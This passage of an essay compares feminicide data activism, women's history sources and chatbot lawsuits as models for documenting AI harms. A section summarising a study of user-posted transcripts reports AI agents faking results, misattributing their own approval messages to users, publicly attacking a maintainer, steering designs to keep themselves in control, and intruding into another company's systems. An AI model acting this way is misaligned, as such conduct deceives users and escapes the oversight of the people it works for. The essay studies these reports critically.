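Each week the groups rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made their work easier or less taxing. The group tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women gave an average of 2.55, the one tracking police killings of Black women 2.75, and the one tracking feminicides of Black women 2.83. The other groups averaged 3.86. With only seven groups, the exact scores don't deserve much weight, but the averages for these three groups were all below the midpoint of 3.

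Dogan offers several possible reasons. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, the search query may have missed such articles, or journalists may write about these victims differently. Some killings may have received no coverage. Bhargava and colleagues add that reports often omit a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans people, so the words a specialised classifier needs may be absent or wrong. Many Black and Indigenous outlets also publish on Facebook, as PDFs or only offline, where the software couldn't reach them.

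Better training can fix only some of this. The test on 74 articles could not have revealed the rest, because unreported killings have no articles to include in it.

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team worked with activists to collect and label more of the articles that the models handled badly, and built models for particular groups of women. For police killings, the team combined two classifiers. They trained the first on all the articles to recognise police violence, and the second only on articles about police violence to pick out the feminicides. In early evaluations, a much higher share of the articles returned by the specialised models were relevant than with the general model. This helps the people reading the alerts, but it doesn't show how many cases the models still miss.

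Bhargava and colleagues report that 26 groups came to use the alerts, which processed around 100,000 stories a day. Women Count USA's query alone matched about 15,000 stories a day in the largest news service. The classifier forwarded 0.94 per cent of those matches, or roughly 140 a day at that volume. Wilcox found 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen before. But when the academic archive that supplied much of the news broke down in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months.

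The researchers had considered building software that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database by itself, but the activists rejected the idea. D'Ignazio told MIT News that they saw bearing witness as an important part of the work, and they wanted a person to decide whether each killing was a feminicide.

Researchers at Northeastern University now supply similar alerts to groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues held workshops where activists and journalists labelled news about feminicide together. The aim was a "tactical consensus", a working agreement on labels among people who may still see a case differently. Current language models would classify the articles far more accurately than a logistic regression from 2021, but the gaps in press coverage would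 remain.

### What AI incident databases could borrow

Atherton's search of the Kosovo press was already active, but Suárez Val goes further by searching for the words of people who have misunderstood the case. A report of an AI harm that nobody has attributed to AI won't contain the word "algorithm". It might mention a "computer error" that stopped somebody's benefits, or a suspect whom police identified through "investigative means". The AIM's tags would probably miss such a report. Searching for these phrases would bring in a lot of irrelevant material, which a classifier could help to sort. But a classifier trained only on existing database entries would probably work best on the kinds of harm that the press already covers well.

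Editors of AI incident databases could also reclassify old cases. Activists label a killing a feminicide without waiting for a prosecutor to do so, and an editor could likewise return to an old wrongful arrest when evidence emerges that face recognition was involved. Evidence of AI involvement is usually harder to get, though. Neighbours and relatives often know that a killer was the victim's husband, while the proof that software influenced a decision may exist only in the files of the organisation that used it.

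The activists' care for the people they record is worth copying, though AI incident databases may need to be more cautious about naming victims. Families of murdered women have asked projects to include the women so that their names are remembered. A teenager whose classmates made fake nude images of her may not want to be named, and a searchable entry with her name could prolong the harm. Database maintainers could remove details on request, as Suárez Val does, and consider what a detail implies about the person before recording it, as Wilcox does.

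The comparison is weakest at the first filter, detection, because a killing usually leaves a body and a death certificate. Activists can then dispute the official label on a death that the state has already counted. Some killings are harder to detect. Castello keeps one document for missing women and another for feminicides, and moves a case from the first to the second if the woman turns out to have been murdered. A column in Vocero cites Irinea Buendía Cortés, who concluded from field research that many deaths recorded as suicides in Mexico are feminicides.

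With AI, these exceptions may be closer to the norm. Activists' methods should work best where an institution records the event for its own purposes, as the police record an arrest or a benefits office records a stopped payment. The lender in the credit-scoring case may also have a file on every refusal, but each file would show an ordinary business decision, and no outsider would have a list of the people refused.

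## Letters, diaries and memoirs, and what AI users report themselves

Historians of women have used diaries, letters and memoirs to find some of the people missing from official files. AI users now record their own experiences in complaints, forum posts and screenshots. Such accounts can reveal a harm without a journalist's help, but a reader who wasn't there has to decide how much to believe. Two cases from women's history show how historians do this.

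### A diary of ordinary births

Martha Ballard was a midwife in Hallowell, Maine. She began a diary in 1785, at 50, and kept it for 27 years. When she died in 1812, her obituary gave only her age and her husband's name. Without the diary, we could not even be certain that she had been a midwife, according to DoHistory, a website about Ballard and her world.

Historians knew about Martha Ballard's diary long before anyone treated it as an important source. According to Bloom's *Midwife mortician physician pharmacist* (1990), the few men who had read it found much of it "trivial and unimportant". Even a 1977 feminist history of midwifery criticized its domestic trivia. Laurel Thatcher Ulrich argued in *A Midwife's Tale* (1990) that the diary's value lay in its repetition.

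Ballard recorded 814 deliveries. For 768 of them she gave no medical detail beyond "delivered" or "safe delivered", and only the other 46 entries hint at a complication. Ulrich could work out that 5.6 per cent of the deliveries were difficult only because Ballard also recorded the routine ones, which supply what work on AI incidents calls the exposure.

They also made it possible to calculate a death rate. None of Ballard's patients died during delivery and five died in the weeks afterwards, which is about 6 deaths per thousand births recorded in the diary. Ulrich contrasts this with London and Dublin hospitals of the time, where she puts the rate at 30 to 200 per thousand. Those figures seem to come from the hospitals' worst years. The highest is from a single year in which 14 of 63 women died. Over longer periods, the hospital rates in her table run from about 8 to 28 per thousand, which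 is still higher than Ballard's.

A count of complications also depends on who is counting. James Farrington, a New Hampshire physician of the next generation, classed 20 per cent of his 1,233 deliveries as other than natural. Ulrich thinks doctors had made birth more complicated by using drugs and forceps, but also that Farrington noticed anomalies Ballard would have passed over. Counts from two AI incident databases with different definitions would differ in the same way.

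The diary also records women's paid work. Ballard marked each birth with a sign to show she had received her fee, often six shillings and once as much as 24. A local merchant's ledger from the same years covers mostly lumber, fish and furs, and almost every account, including the Ballards', is under a man's name. In the diary, Ballard's daughters weave cloth and neighbours lend each other loom parts. Ulrich concluded from entries like these that the household had two economies that depended on each other, one managed by men and one by women.

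### What the diary adds to a court record

In August 1789 Rebecca Foster was in Hallowell without her husband, Isaac, whom the town had recently dismissed as its minister. On 1 October Ballard wrote in her diary that Foster had "sworn a Rape on a number of men", among them the local judge, Joseph North. The town's historians later wrote at length about Isaac's quarrels with his congregation but did not mention Rebecca.

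Very little survives in the court's own files. DoHistory's *The Official Story* lists the indictment, the verdict, the names of the witnesses and some expense reports, but no testimony. North was charged with an assault on 9 August with intent to rape. Foster accused two other men of similar assaults on 3 and 6 August.

Ballard's diary shows that the charge was milder than Foster's accusation. Ballard attended a preliminary hearing in December and wrote that Foster had sworn North broke open her door and raped her. Rape carried the death penalty, and according to DoHistory, grand juries often reduced the charge to attempted rape because a conviction was then more likely. A historian with only the indictment might have concluded that Foster had accused North of attempted rape.

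Foster confided in Ballard on 19 August, ten days after the alleged attack, but Ballard's diary entry for that day only lists the houses where she called and says she felt tired. Ballard wrote down the conversation four months later, when, as DoHistory's *Martha Ballard's Story* points out, she had just given evidence and expected to give it again in a higher court. In that later entry, Foster said that people had thrown stones at her house and tried to get in, and that North had treated her worse than anyone else had.

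Three days after writing this, Ballard turned the diary on its side and added more in the margins. In her first account she had listened without asking questions. Now she remembered Foster saying that North had slept with a woman who was not his wife, and remembered begging Foster never to repeat it. Ulrich sees no reason to think Ballard consciously reshaped her testimony, but finds it obvious that the hearing had affected Ballard's memory.

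The dull August entries also help to check Ballard's memory. In December, she wasn't quite sure that a second conversation with Foster had taken place on 25 August. Her entry for that day reads "I went to see Mrs Foster". She wrote it weeks before the accusation became public, so she can hardly have invented the visit to support the case. The entry does not confirm what Foster told her.

The date mattered because Foster gave birth the following April, and a sceptic could have argued that she invented a rape to explain an awkward pregnancy. Ballard could testify that Foster had complained about North before anybody could have known she was pregnant. Ballard also had reasons to say as little as possible, since North was her neighbour and, as agent for the big local landowners, her husband's employer.

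The jury acquitted North in July 1790, "to the great surprise of all that I heard speak of it", Ballard wrote. Ulrich does not claim to know what happened in August, and finds that every attempt to solve the mystery deepens it. Ballard's diary does show what Foster alleged, whom she told and how soon.

### How a historian identified an author

Harriet Jacobs escaped from slavery and wrote a memoir, *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl*. She had finished the manuscript by 1858, according to an encyclopedia entry on the book. One publisher went bankrupt before printing it, and it appeared in 1861 under the pseudonym Linda Brent. Lydia Maria Child, a well-known white writer, edited it.

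Readers soon forgot the book, and most scholars who knew it assumed that Child had written it. The historian John Blassingame found it "too melodramatic" to be a real slave narrative, as Library of America's *From American Antislavery Writings* (2013) recounts. This was a judgement about style, and nobody had yet compared the book with Jacobs's other writing.

Jean Fagan Yellin took up the question in 1971, just after finishing her dissertation. She needed writing by Jacobs that Child had not edited, and she found it in the papers of Amy Post, an abolitionist in Rochester, New York. Jacobs had lived with Post and her husband for much of 1849 and stayed in touch after she left (Shapiro, *Post Project Essays*). Yellin located dozens of Jacobs's letters, which matched the memoir in both style and content.

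Yellin also had to establish how much Child had contributed to the book as its editor. According to Dickinson College, the letters Yellin made public in 1981 included one in which Child described her role as that of an editor. This is good evidence but not conclusive by itself, because an abolitionist who had made up a slave narrative would also have had a motive to call herself its editor. It is convincing because it agrees with Jacobs's private letters to someone else.

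Authorship was only part of the problem, because a real author can still invent events. Jacobs's brother John also published an account, *A True Tale of Slavery*, in London in 1861. According to the publisher's description of a later edition of her memoir (Jacobs and Jacobs), it covers many of the same people, places and events. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since the siblings would have talked about their childhood, but John didn't need Child to tell him what had happened.

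Yellin searched for decades with the help of archivists and found more than 900 documents, about 300 of which appear in UNC Press' *The Harriet Jacobs Family Papers*. Her 1987 edition of the memoir misidentified Jacobs's father, and she published a correction in 1994, according to the bibliography *Jacobs, Harriet*. The mistake did not reopen the question of who wrote the book, which had been settled on other evidence.

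### Five questions for a first-person account

Ulrich and Yellin asked much the same things of their sources, and the same questions apply to anyone's account of their own life.

One question is who wrote the text, which took years to settle for Jacobs. Another is who it was written for. The Irish sisters Martha and Katherine Wilmot expected relatives and friends to read their travel letters aloud and pass them round. In a letter of 1807, Katherine called the memoirs of their Russian patron, Princess Dashkova, "not fit to read". Somebody later glued a sheet of paper over the passage. Wolf (2018), in *Reading Silence in the Long Nineteenth-Century Women's Life Writing Archive*, suspects it was Martha, who later edited the memoirs.

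A historian also asks how soon after the event the person wrote. Wolf describes research showing that Claire Clairmont, Mary Shelley's stepsister, later invented letters that seem to report on her youthful flight with Mary and Percy Shelley. The letters are still of interest, mainly as evidence of what she wanted people to believe about her youth.

Only part of what a person wrote may survive. The local historian Charles Nash copied about a third of Ballard's diary for a history that was not published until 1961, and he left out the rape trial. Readers didn't see those entries until someone returned to the original diary, which had passed through Ballard's daughter's family to a great-great-granddaughter, a doctor who gave it to the Maine State Library in 1930. Sometimes a historian can work out what is missing. Most of Jane Franklin's letters are lost, but her brother often mentioned their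 contents in his replies, and The Appendix's *Thinking Outside the Archival Box* describes how her biographer used his letters to reconstruct hers.

The last question is what independent evidence confirms the account. This can be an earlier record rather than another witness. Ballard's own August entry qualifies because she wrote it before there was a case to support.

### Complaints, forums and donated chats

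The same questions show how the main kinds of first-person evidence about AI differ.

| Type of account | Who it is for | What could confirm it | What to be careful about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | An official who might act | The date on which the agency received it | The form and the hope of redress shape the story |
| Account given to a support group | Others who have had a similar experience | Messages, medical or bank records | Members may come to describe things alike |
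| Forum post | Strangers, often other users | The date of the post, replies from people who tried the same thing | The author may be anonymous or delete the post |
| Posted screenshot | The public | The full conversation, if the user kept it | Cropping and forgery |
| Donated chat history | Researchers | The company's copy | Donors choose whether to take part and may delete things first |

A complaint to a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, resembles Ballard's December entry. The writer is writing for an official reader and may be describing events from months earlier. But the agency's copy has a date that the writer can't change. If someone complained about a chatbot before newspapers reported similar cases, she can't have got the idea from those reports.

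People who distrust accounts gathered by a support group usually suspect the organisers of coaching. Jacobs's memoir is a useful precedent because campaigners were involved from beginning to end, and it was still her own account of her life. Post persuaded her to write it to promote the abolitionist cause, and Child edited it and helped find the money, as Hessney explains in *Lydia Maria Child to Harriet Jacobs Letter*. To help researchers believe its members, a support group could keep each person's first statement verbatim, with the date, before anyone edits it or the members compare their stories.

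Jacobs used a pseudonym too, so anonymity alone is not a strong reason to dismiss a forum post. But an anonymous post can be harder to check. Yellin could search archives for more of Jacobs's writing, while a researcher who finds an alarming post from an account with no other activity may have nothing to compare it with.

Donated chat histories are the nearest thing to Ballard's diary, because a user who hands over every conversation from the past year includes the boring ones. A researcher can then see how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice, what the user had asked, and whether the trouble began before or after a crisis in the user's life. A researcher can't learn this from a screenshot of the worst reply. But donors can remove embarrassing conversations from their histories, leaving less trace than the Wilmots could when they covered a paragraph.

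### Looking for transcripts on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, April 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tested whether researchers could find AI misbehaviour by searching for transcripts that users had posted themselves. The team looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour, such as an AI agent ignoring an explicit instruction. They thought news-based databases would miss most of this, because an agent that deletes a programmer's files is rarely news.

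They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI and contain either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear. It also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model then discarded the posts that were clearly unrelated to scheming, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 remained. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and any attached images and scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one, although the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher. The researchers then merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, which left 698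 incidents.

Most of these, 516 of the 698, had the minimum qualifying score of 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The case that scored 8 is also among the best documented. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer called Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, which included no request for anything of the kind. A historian would be satisfied with these sources, which include a document, a second witness and some evidence of who was responsible for what.

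Few of the others have comparable support. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared links reliable because users can't alter them, but screenshots are easy to fake. The main protection was the classifier, which they had told to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims. A convincing forgery would probably still pass. They suggest contacting the people who posted, which would be essential for some uses of the data.

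To test the model's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts that the team had chosen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their average score was 0.77. This is respectable, although an average of two people's scores is easier to match than either person's. The test also shows only that the model scored posts much as experts would, and the experts could not tell from a post whether its story was true. Some of the posts were about Claude, which could bias the scores because the classifier was built on Claude.

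Yellin's question about authorship also applies to transcripts. In one incident, Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and later attributed the message to the user. A reader who assumed that the user had written all the user messages would have wrongly blamed the user.

Many of the posts also include a confession from the agent. One agent had recommended a design that kept it in charge of other programs, and it blamed a "control bias" when the user challenged it. Another had faked results and, when confronted, said it wanted the user to stop being angry. These explanations deserve less trust than Ballard's marginal notes, because a language model asked to account for its behaviour will usually produce something plausible, particularly if the question suggests an answer. The transcript is good evidence of what the agent did but not of why. This is a serious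 limitation in a study of scheming, because scheming depends on what the system was trying to achieve.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction by 1.3. The rise is therefore unlikely to have come merely from more people complaining about AI. But it doesn't show that the systems were becoming more devious, and the researchers mention greater use of agents and better evidence in users' posts as other possible causes. They have no figures for how many people were using agents, so they have no counterpart to Ballard's 768 uneventful births. Their search excluded uneventful uses of agents by design, since few people post screenshots of an agent that followed instructions.

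### Who leaves an account

Ballard was unusual in being able to keep a diary. Her mother signed with a mark, and DoHistory's *Martha Ballard's Diary Online* notes that very few women of Ballard's generation left any writing. The diary also survived only because her descendants kept its loose pages for more than 70 years. Jacobs is even more exceptional. Yellin found that she was the only African-American woman held in slavery whose papers are known to exist (Pace University, 2007).

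Most people left far less. The Appendix describes the journalist Gaiutra Bahadur's search for her great-grandmother Sujaria, who sailed from India to Guyana in 1903 as an indentured labourer. At first, nearly everything Bahadur knew about Sujaria came from a one-page exit permit. Her book is mostly about indentured women as a group, and one page consists almost entirely of questions about Sujaria that Bahadur couldn't answer.

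The people who post transcripts are also a select group. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many of its users work with AI or are interested in AI safety. These users read an agent's logs, recognise odd behaviour and know how to describe it. Unsurprisingly, many of the incidents involve programming, and most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, often because the user had a backup. Someone who lost files without understanding how would have been much less likely to write a post that the search could find.

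The posts also had to mention AI. Alvi Choudhury, who at first blamed his wrongful arrest on an officer's prejudice, could have written an accurate account of it without using any of the search terms. The borrowers in the credit-scoring case have no transcript to post because they never conversed with the system that lowered their scores. In such cases, people can describe the refusal or the arrest in a first-person account, but not the system's part in it.

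Some people could describe what happened but prefer not to. Wolf argues that gaps in women's papers are sometimes a sign that the women controlled what they left behind. A user who told a chatbot about an affair or about feeling suicidal one night may have the clearest evidence of harm but be the least willing to publish it. Letting users donate their conversations confidentially might reach a few of these people, but it would not reach children whose parents don't know about the conversations.

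### Can a self-report establish cause?

Critics object that self-reports can't show what caused a harm. Someone who developed delusions after months of talking to a chatbot might have become ill anyway, and might have talked to it so much because the illness had already begun. A user whose files disappeared may have forgotten giving an AI agent permission to delete them. People are often honest but wrong about causes, so checking their honesty doesn't answer the objection.

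The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. If an agent deleted a database, the session log may show the instruction, the command and the result, which leaves little to dispute. With a delusion or a suicide, a transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who used the chatbot with similar people who didn't, and individual accounts can't replace that comparison, however many there are.

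Dates can still rule out some of the alternatives, as they did for Rebecca Foster. If a donated chat history shows months of ordinary conversation before the first strange belief appears, the illness is less likely to have come first. If the strange beliefs are there from the first day, the chatbot can't have started them, though it may have made them worse.

Medicine has long worked with the same uncertainty. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't be sure of any single report, but a cluster of similar ones is a reason to investigate. First-person accounts of AI harm can already be used this way, as long as nobody treats them as a count. The 698 incidents don't even establish a minimum, because some of them may be forgeries or misunderstandings. To establish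 one, somebody would have to go back to the people who posted, ask for the full logs, and count only the cases that the logs confirmed.

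## Court records and lawsuits

Someone who posts a screenshot of a chatbot can ignore a researcher who asks for the full log, but would find it much harder to ignore a court, which can make witnesses testify and parties hand over papers. A clerk writes down the testimony, and the court keeps the file in case somebody appeals or sues again. Court archives therefore hold the words of many people who left no diaries or letters.

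Witnesses also mention things that have little to do with the dispute. Eighteenth-century women kept pencil tallies of debts with their neighbours, but nobody preserved the tallies. Historians learned about these dealings from off-hand remarks in court testimony, according to History News Network's *What Historians Could Teach Senators on the Judiciary Committee*.

Court files have gaps too, such as the missing testimony in Rebecca Foster's case. A verdict is evidence only of what a judge or jury believed, and for a long time few judges or jurors were women. As late as 1961, the US Supreme Court ruled that Florida could routinely leave women off its jury rolls.

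### Asking a king for a pardon

In sixteenth-century France, someone who had killed without planning to could ask the king for a letter of remission, which pardoned the crime. Natalie Zemon Davis's *Fiction in the Archives* (1987) uses almost 200 of these letters to examine the stories people told to get a pardon. *Criminal Defense as Narrative*, Fraher's (1988) review of the book, explains that by "fiction" Davis meant the shaping of events into a story, not lies.

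Her first example is Thomas Manny, a poor ploughman of about 36 from Sens. He had killed his wife, who he said was unfaithful, and he was in prison awaiting trial. The king freed him "without penalty, and without infamy", as Brown recounts in *The Value of 'Narrativity' in the Appraisal of Historical Documents*.

Several people shaped a letter like Manny's. The supplicant, a relative or a lawyer took the story to a royal notary, who added the standard opening and closing phrases and tied the facts to a recognised ground for pardon. The clerk translated dialect into French, cut blasphemies and sometimes replaced a roundabout expression with a legal term. The supplicant then had to present the letter to a criminal court, where the victim's relatives could challenge it before the judges decided whether to ratify it.

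Manny's wife could not give her side, so the letter is poor evidence of whether she was unfaithful, but it is much better evidence of what a ploughman and a notary expected a king to forgive.

The law accepted different excuses from men and women. A man could plead "hot anger" if his wife had dishonoured him, but a woman whose husband beat her could not, because people assumed a husband was entitled to beat a disobedient wife. She had to rely more on suggesting the death was an accident. Anyone who used the letters to count the causes of killings would probably overcount accidents among the women.

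Davis believes that the letters reflect the supplicants more than the notaries. Fraher suspects that lawyers shaped the letters more than she allows. He points to research on English juries, which regularly embellished the facts of a killing until they amounted to self-defence. Davis replies that French supplicants had to defend their stories in court, which limited what they could invent. But as Fraher notes, lawyers had been coaching witnesses since the thirteenth century, and a coached supplicant only had to be consistent and avoid facts that others could disprove. Their disagreement matters most to a historian who wants to quote a letter as a ploughman's own words.

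### Insults in the London church courts

Laura Gowing's *Domestic Dangers* (1996) uses records of London lawsuits over sexual insults, marriage contracts and separations from about 1560 to 1640. Married women generally could not sue in their own names at common law, but they could in the church courts. In sexual slander cases, the most common type in the church courts, women sued up to five times as often as men.

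The courts' rules limited what these women could sue over. Church courts dealt with sin, so a woman could sue a neighbour for calling her a whore but generally not for calling her a thief, which was a matter for the secular courts. A historian who took the church court files as a fair sample of street quarrels would conclude that Londoners rarely insulted women about anything but sex. Clerks also rewrote witnesses' answers in the third person and in set phrases, but they had more reason to record the insult itself accurately, because the case depended on it.

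Gowing reads the testimony as layered storytelling, as Davis does with the pardon letters. She argues that sexual honour meant such different things for men and women that the two can't be compared on one scale. She also treats the lawsuits as strong evidence that women used the law for their own purposes, something a historian could not have learned from the common-law rules.

A court file exists only if somebody sued. In a doctoral thesis on provincial church courts, Wilkinson found that the poorest people could not bring cases, so those who sued were "barely solvent workers" and people of middling rank. A woman who shouted back at her neighbour, or let the insult pass, usually left no record either. The files show how women fought over their reputations in court, but we can't use them to estimate how often women were insulted.

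### A family finds the chats

Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to produce similar records. One of the best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents knew he used ChatGPT but thought of it as a study tool. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media, but they found months of conversations about suicide. "We only found out by chance," his father told a US Senate subcommittee (Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*). If they had not looked, his death would have failed the attribution filter, and no database would have connected it to AI.

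Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI* (Raine and Raine, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users about the danger, and that this caused the death of their son, Adam. They say Adam began by asking the chatbot for help with homework, came to confide in it, and received information about suicide methods and encouragement to keep his plans from his family.

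The complaint quotes Adam's messages at length. This is unusual, since Jiao and colleagues found no child's own account in the incidents they studied. But his parents' lawyers chose the passages and arranged them under headings that trace his path from homework to crisis. The lawyers also had to fit the facts to recognised legal claims, as the notary had to fit Manny's story to a ground for pardon.

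Some of the figures in the complaint should be treated with care. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and they present this as what the systems recorded at the time. But in written answers to senators two months later, the father wrote only that "we believe" the systems were flagging Adam's chats (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). He also attributed another of the complaint's figures, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, to the family's own analysis.

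The lawyers may have produced the flag counts by running the saved chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the counts show what the tool could detect. Only OpenAI's internal records could show what anyone at the company saw or stored in early 2025.

### The company's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, arguing that Adam's full chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. It also blamed his misuse of the platform (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing"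 and said the company was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025).

The two sides disagree less about the transcript than this exchange suggests. In their complaint, the parents quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, though they allege that the conversation then continued. More than 100 referrals and 1,275 mentions of suicide could both be correct counts of the same chats. The two sides mainly disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot.

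In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco granted a request to have one court manage the Raines' case together with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order does not give the Raines' reasons, but they were probably concerned in part about delay. The judge paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take over, and barred motions about the exchange of evidence in the meantime.

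The coordinated proceeding later grew to 19 lawsuits, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By mid-October 2026, lawyers were still filing cases they expected to join it. No court appears to have ruled by then on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and the parents' claims and the company's defence are both still unproven.

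The number of cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The petition for coordination describes the product's alleged defects in almost the same words as the Raines' complaint, including "24/7 availability capable of supplanting human relationships". Some of the same lawyers worked on both documents. A historian who found one phrase in a dozen pardon letters would suspect that the notary had supplied it, and a researcher should be equally careful about assuming that each family separately noticed what a shared phrase describes. The chats are better evidence of a pattern, because the users wrote their messages before they or their families had lawyers.

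### The attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms in the complaints, including encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

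The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Some of their allegations have no private victim. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

The eight suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are closer to one account than to eight. They could still produce different records, because each court will decide for itself what to admit and make public. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, which a federal judge later sent back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Courts in nine states may therefore consider much the same claims.

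State suits can partly make up for the private cases that are never brought. A private case requires a person who knows about the harm, connects it to a product and finds a lawyer. American lawyers often take injury cases in return for a share of the damages. This helps families who couldn't otherwise pay, but it favours deaths and severe injuries over small losses spread among thousands of people. An attorney general who alleges deception can usually sue over what a company told the public, without waiting for an injured customer to complain.

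Even so, most possible cases will never reach a court. Matthew Raine told senators about Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. This is a rough estimate of exposure, and the chatbot may not have contributed to any of those deaths. But compared with that estimate, few families seem to have sued as the Raines did, either because they had no reason to blame the chatbot or because they never saw the chats.

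### Discovery, sealing and settlement

A family that sues a company starts with only its own evidence. It gets the company's evidence through discovery, the exchange of evidence under a court's authority before trial. Each side can demand documents, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses in recorded sessions called depositions. If one side refuses, the other can ask the judge to order it to comply.

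A lawsuit may be the only way for an outsider to see what a company knew about an AI harm. The Raines had their son's conversations, but not the safety tests of the model he used, the staff's messages about it or whatever the monitoring systems stored. The lawyers who asked for coordination told the court to expect terabytes of data and many depositions.

Discovery gives records only to the parties in a lawsuit. Judges often forbid the parties to share what they receive, and outsiders see only what somebody later files openly or uses at trial. Some cases may never get that far. Senator Cory Booker, in a question to Matthew Raine, said that several AI companies' terms of service force disputes into private arbitration and describe users' chat logs as "proprietary data" that can't be disclosed in litigation. Raine replied that no company should be able to use fine print to hide evidence of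 harm to children.

A court can also seal a document, so that the judge and the parties can read it but the public can't. OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted Adam's chats selectively, and filed the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material it made public (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)). For a time, outsiders could read the family's selection and the company's summary but couldn't check either against the full transcripts. In December OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision.

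Privacy is a good reason for sealing, particularly when a dead teenager may have written about friends and relatives who have no part in the case. But the family was the side that wanted to seal less. A judge in such a case could order the parties to remove names and dangerous details and publish the rest, which would still protect most of the people that sealing protects.

Most civil cases in the United States end before trial, many in a settlement. The defendant typically pays without admitting fault, and the terms are often confidential. Character.AI settled a case over a teenager's suicide, so no jury will decide in that case whether its chatbot was to blame. The family may have got what it needed, and it would be unfair to expect grieving parents to go through a trial for the benefit of researchers, but the loss to the record is still considerable.

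A settlement can also make internal documents public if somebody insists on it. When American states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, they required the companies to put millions of them online, and researchers have used them ever since. The attorneys general suing OpenAI could ask for something similar. They are better placed to do so than a single family because they act for the public and can more easily turn down an offer.

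### Does liability keep harms out of writing?

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks companies don't share their incidents largely because of the threat of lawsuits. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, June 2026), he looks back on eight years of work. He had expected companies and governments to contribute to a shared collection of incident data, as airlines and their regulators do, but they mostly have not.

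His explanation starts from tort law, which lets people sue over injuries. A plaintiff has to prove a harm, and an incident report describes one. If a company's engineers write a frank account of what went wrong and why, a plaintiff may later obtain it through discovery, so the companies that understand the failures best have the most reason not to write them down.

McGregor thinks the danger to companies is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case over social media addiction. The Lanier Law Firm puts the damages at $6 million, which is trivial for companies of that size, but the parties to about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the result.

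This account of the companies' incentives is plausible, but McGregor does not name a company that stopped recording harms because it feared a lawsuit. Companies could also keep incidents to themselves to avoid embarrassment, cost or helping competitors. Until recently, few laws required them to report anything.

He also acknowledges that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model. If so, liability may affect what companies call their records more than whether they keep any. A lawyer who asks a company for its "incident reports" might get nothing, even if a request for complaints, bug reports and flagged conversations might produce thousands of pages. Women's papers can be missed in the same way when archivists have filed them under their husbands' names.

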